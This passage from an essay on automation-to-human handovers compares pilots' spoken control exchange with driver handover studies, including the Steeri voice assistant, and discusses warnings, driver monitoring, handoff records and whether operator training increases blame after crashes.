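Kahn and colleagues want standards for what users must understand before they operate such systems. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams to work out how examiners could test people on Level 3 cars. A test would at least show that drivers once had the skill, but a driver who passes at 20 and next has to take over in an emergency at 23 may have lost much of it.

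### How pilots exchange the controls

Pilots have a spoken procedure for transferring control. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, recommends it in *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) because numerous accidents had happened when two pilots misunderstood which of them was flying. An instructor who wants a student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls." The instructor repeats the first sentence and looks to check that the student has them.

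The student and instructor use the same words with the roles reversed to return control. The student must keep flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls," so that somebody is always flying. In an emergency, the instructor can skip the exchange, take the controls and calmly announce it. AOPA's *I've got it, you've got it, who's got it?*, an article from an American pilots' association, says that crews outside training also need a transfer that both pilots understand.

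The co-pilots of Air France 447 took control from each other without speaking, which is the confusion the procedure should prevent. But the procedure could not have helped with the first handoff, from the autopilot, because the autopilot had already disconnected when its alarm sounded. A machine can wait for a person to confirm a handoff only if it alerts them while it can still do the job.

The recipient also learns nothing about the situation from the exchange. A pilot can correctly say "I have the flight controls" without knowing that the aircraft is about to stall.

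### Handovers modelled on shift changes

Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, looked for ways to pass on that kind of information by borrowing from shift changes in hospitals, power plants and air traffic control. They put 40 drivers, in pairs of strangers, into a simulator with two steering wheels. One person drove, playing the part of the automation, and then handed over to the other. Each pair tried four methods:

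- The outgoing driver went through a checklist and the incoming driver repeated each item.
- The outgoing driver quizzed the incoming one about the same items, for example by asking what was in the left lane.
- The incoming driver asked whatever they wanted to know.
- The incoming driver got a 60-second countdown and no information, as in a design from Volvo.

The pairs also handed over in their own way before and after trying these methods. The share of these handovers that included no information about the road or the car fell from 85 per cent to 30 per cent. So even people about to give up control of a moving car rarely think to brief the next driver until someone shows them how.

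Drivers saw the value of repeating the checklist but disliked doing it. In nine comments they said it improved safety, and in nine they called it frustrating. The countdown was quick, but drivers complained that it was unsafe or stressful. They liked being able to ask their own questions because they got the information they wanted, but people cannot ask about a danger they do not suspect.

In his doctoral thesis, *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) used these findings to design a talking assistant called Steeri, whose face appears on the windscreen display. The table compares a routine handover by Steeri with the pilots' exchange and the drivers' checklist.

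| | Pilots | Two drivers with a checklist | Steeri and a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender says first | "You have the flight controls" | "I am ready to handover" | The driver must take control soon and should get ready |
| What information passes | None | Hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action | Answers to the driver's questions |
| What the recipient confirms | "I have the flight controls" | Each item, after putting hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal | "I am ready to take control" |
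| When control passes | When the recipient has the controls and has said so | When the recipient presses a button | When the recipient presses a button, after a prompt from Steeri |

In an emergency, when the driver has no time for a conversation, Steeri leaves out the questions and the confirmation. It tells the driver to put everything down and watch the road, and the automation switches off between one and ten seconds later. The driver then has to take over without pressing anything.

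Clark tested Steeri on 46 drivers, with an experimenter secretly operating its voice. Each driver used a version that answered questions, a version that did not, and a simpler system, based on a Cadillac's, with a coloured light, beeps and short spoken prompts. Drivers moved the steering wheel slightly less after taking over with either version of Steeri than with the simpler system, which suggests somewhat steadier control. Thirty-eight drivers ranked the simpler system last, and 29 preferred the Steeri that answered questions.

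But the questions, the part taken most directly from shift handovers, made no measurable difference to how people drove. They may still help in harder conditions, since the simulated road was nearly straight and drivers did not have to avoid anything. Clark acknowledges that what a driver wants to know may not be what matters most for safety, and suggests that the car should always give the critical information and leave the rest to questions. In another simulator study, Clark, Stanton and Revell found that spoken guidance effectively directed drivers' gaze, so a car could use it to point out a hazard the driver had not thought to ask about.

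### Ability and evidence

Other measures work differently. Some improve what the recipient can do, and some mainly help people to judge the recipient afterwards.

| Measure | Does it change the recipient's real ability? | Does it provide evidence afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Yes, if the recipient uses the time | Only if the system records when it gave the warning |
| Driver monitoring | Yes, if the car responds to what it detects | Yes, but mostly about the driver |
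| Safe stop | No, but less depends on that ability | A little, since it shows that nobody took over |
| Handoff record | No | Yes, about both parties if it covers both |

**Earlier warnings.** Wang and colleagues cite research in which drivers took over best with between 10 and 60 seconds' notice. Liang and colleagues review data in which average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers, so the right notice period also depends on the car. More time does not help people who ignore it. In the CHAT study, drivers who had read the manual had a minute's notice but did not look at the road for the first third of it, so a long warning probably works best for people who have learned how to use it.

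Clark, Stanton and Revell (2020) report in *Automated vehicle handover* that drivers who helped to design handover displays wanted to adjust the timing and form of the alerts themselves. Letting drivers do this could make the alerts more useful, but a driver who had chosen a shorter warning would be easier to blame after a crash.

**Driver monitoring.** The camera in the Uber car in Tempe provided evidence against Rafaela Vasquez after the crash, but it might have saved Elaine Herzberg's life if the car had used it to sound an alert whenever Vasquez looked down for more than a few seconds. A car could also adapt the handoff to what it detects. Wang and colleagues suggest giving longer notice or a stronger warning to someone busy with a task they cannot pause, such as a phone call.

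Camera footage may make blame less fair if it is the only evidence. It shows when the driver looked away but not what the car detected or missed, so jurors would learn much more about the driver's mistakes than about the car's.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car in which people lay back and were sometimes allowed to sleep. When the driver had to take over, the car raised the seat and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, and then the car came to a standstill. The long warning gives a sleepy driver a better chance of responding, and the stop limits the harm if they don't.

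British law will require a safe response of this kind from self-driving cars, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its crew will always need the skill to take over. When a machine gives advice, the equivalent of a safe stop is to hold the decision until someone has reviewed it. That might work for a routine scan, but not for a patient with a brain bleed, who cannot wait.

A record of a handoff can show how much time a driver had to take over. Without the Uber car's log, the company could have truthfully said that the car sounded an alert before the crash, and nobody would have known how late the alert came. A similar record of the 4.30 handover in Leicester might have settled what Hadiza Bawa-Garba told the consultant.

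A useful record would include when the machine signalled for help, what it had detected by then, what information it gave the recipient, how the recipient answered and who had control at each moment. A driver who says "I am ready to take control" has accepted the task but may not have understood the situation, and in court the sentence could sound like an admission of responsibility. Repeating "red car approaching in the left lane" is much better evidence that the driver knew about the car, so the repetition that drivers found so frustrating would be valuable in a dispute.

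### Could training increase the blame?

People might expect a trained operator to cope and blame them more for failing. Some of that extra blame would be fair, because training enables operators to fulfil more duties. If a driver has learned to check the mirrors before taking over and doesn't bother, it is reasonable to blame them more than a driver who never learned.

The extra blame is unfair when it exceeds what the training achieved. Training gained Wang's drivers about 0.8 seconds, which could turn a crash into a near miss when the car gives three seconds' notice but doesn't help when it gives half a second. A juror who hears only that the driver was "fully trained" may not consider how much notice the car gave or how long ago the training took place.

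In the main experiments about blame, Avery, Awad and colleagues, and Beckers and colleagues did not compare trained operators with untrained ones, so these experiments provide no direct evidence on whether training affects blame. The researchers who trained drivers measured reactions and attention, not blame.

Indirect evidence on whether training increases blame is mixed. Beckers and colleagues detected no effect of a driver's perceived ability on blame, so making drivers seem more capable through training might add little blame. But training may also change what people think the driver was obliged to do, especially if it covers legal liability, as Wang's lessons do. The High Court, for example, thought a trainee as senior as Bawa-Garba should have coped. A training certificate could also increase blame, as an unusable manual mode does, by suggesting an ability the driver did not have in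 that moment.

To test the objection, researchers could describe the same crash with a trained or an untrained driver and vary how much warning the car gave. Training should increase blame when the driver had ten seconds, because a trained driver could have used that time. It should make no difference when the driver had half a second. If participants blamed the trained driver more in both cases, they would be expecting trained drivers to cope with any situation.

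Training can also shift blame between an operator and an employer. The Paris appeal court convicted Air France partly because of inadequate training. An airline that trains its pilots realistically removes that fault and gives them a better chance of saving the aircraft, so it is reasonable to expect more of them. But a company that only asks its staff to click through slides may gain the same legal protection without making anyone more capable. Courts should therefore consider what operators practised, how recently, and whether it resembled the emergency, not just whether they had completed a course.
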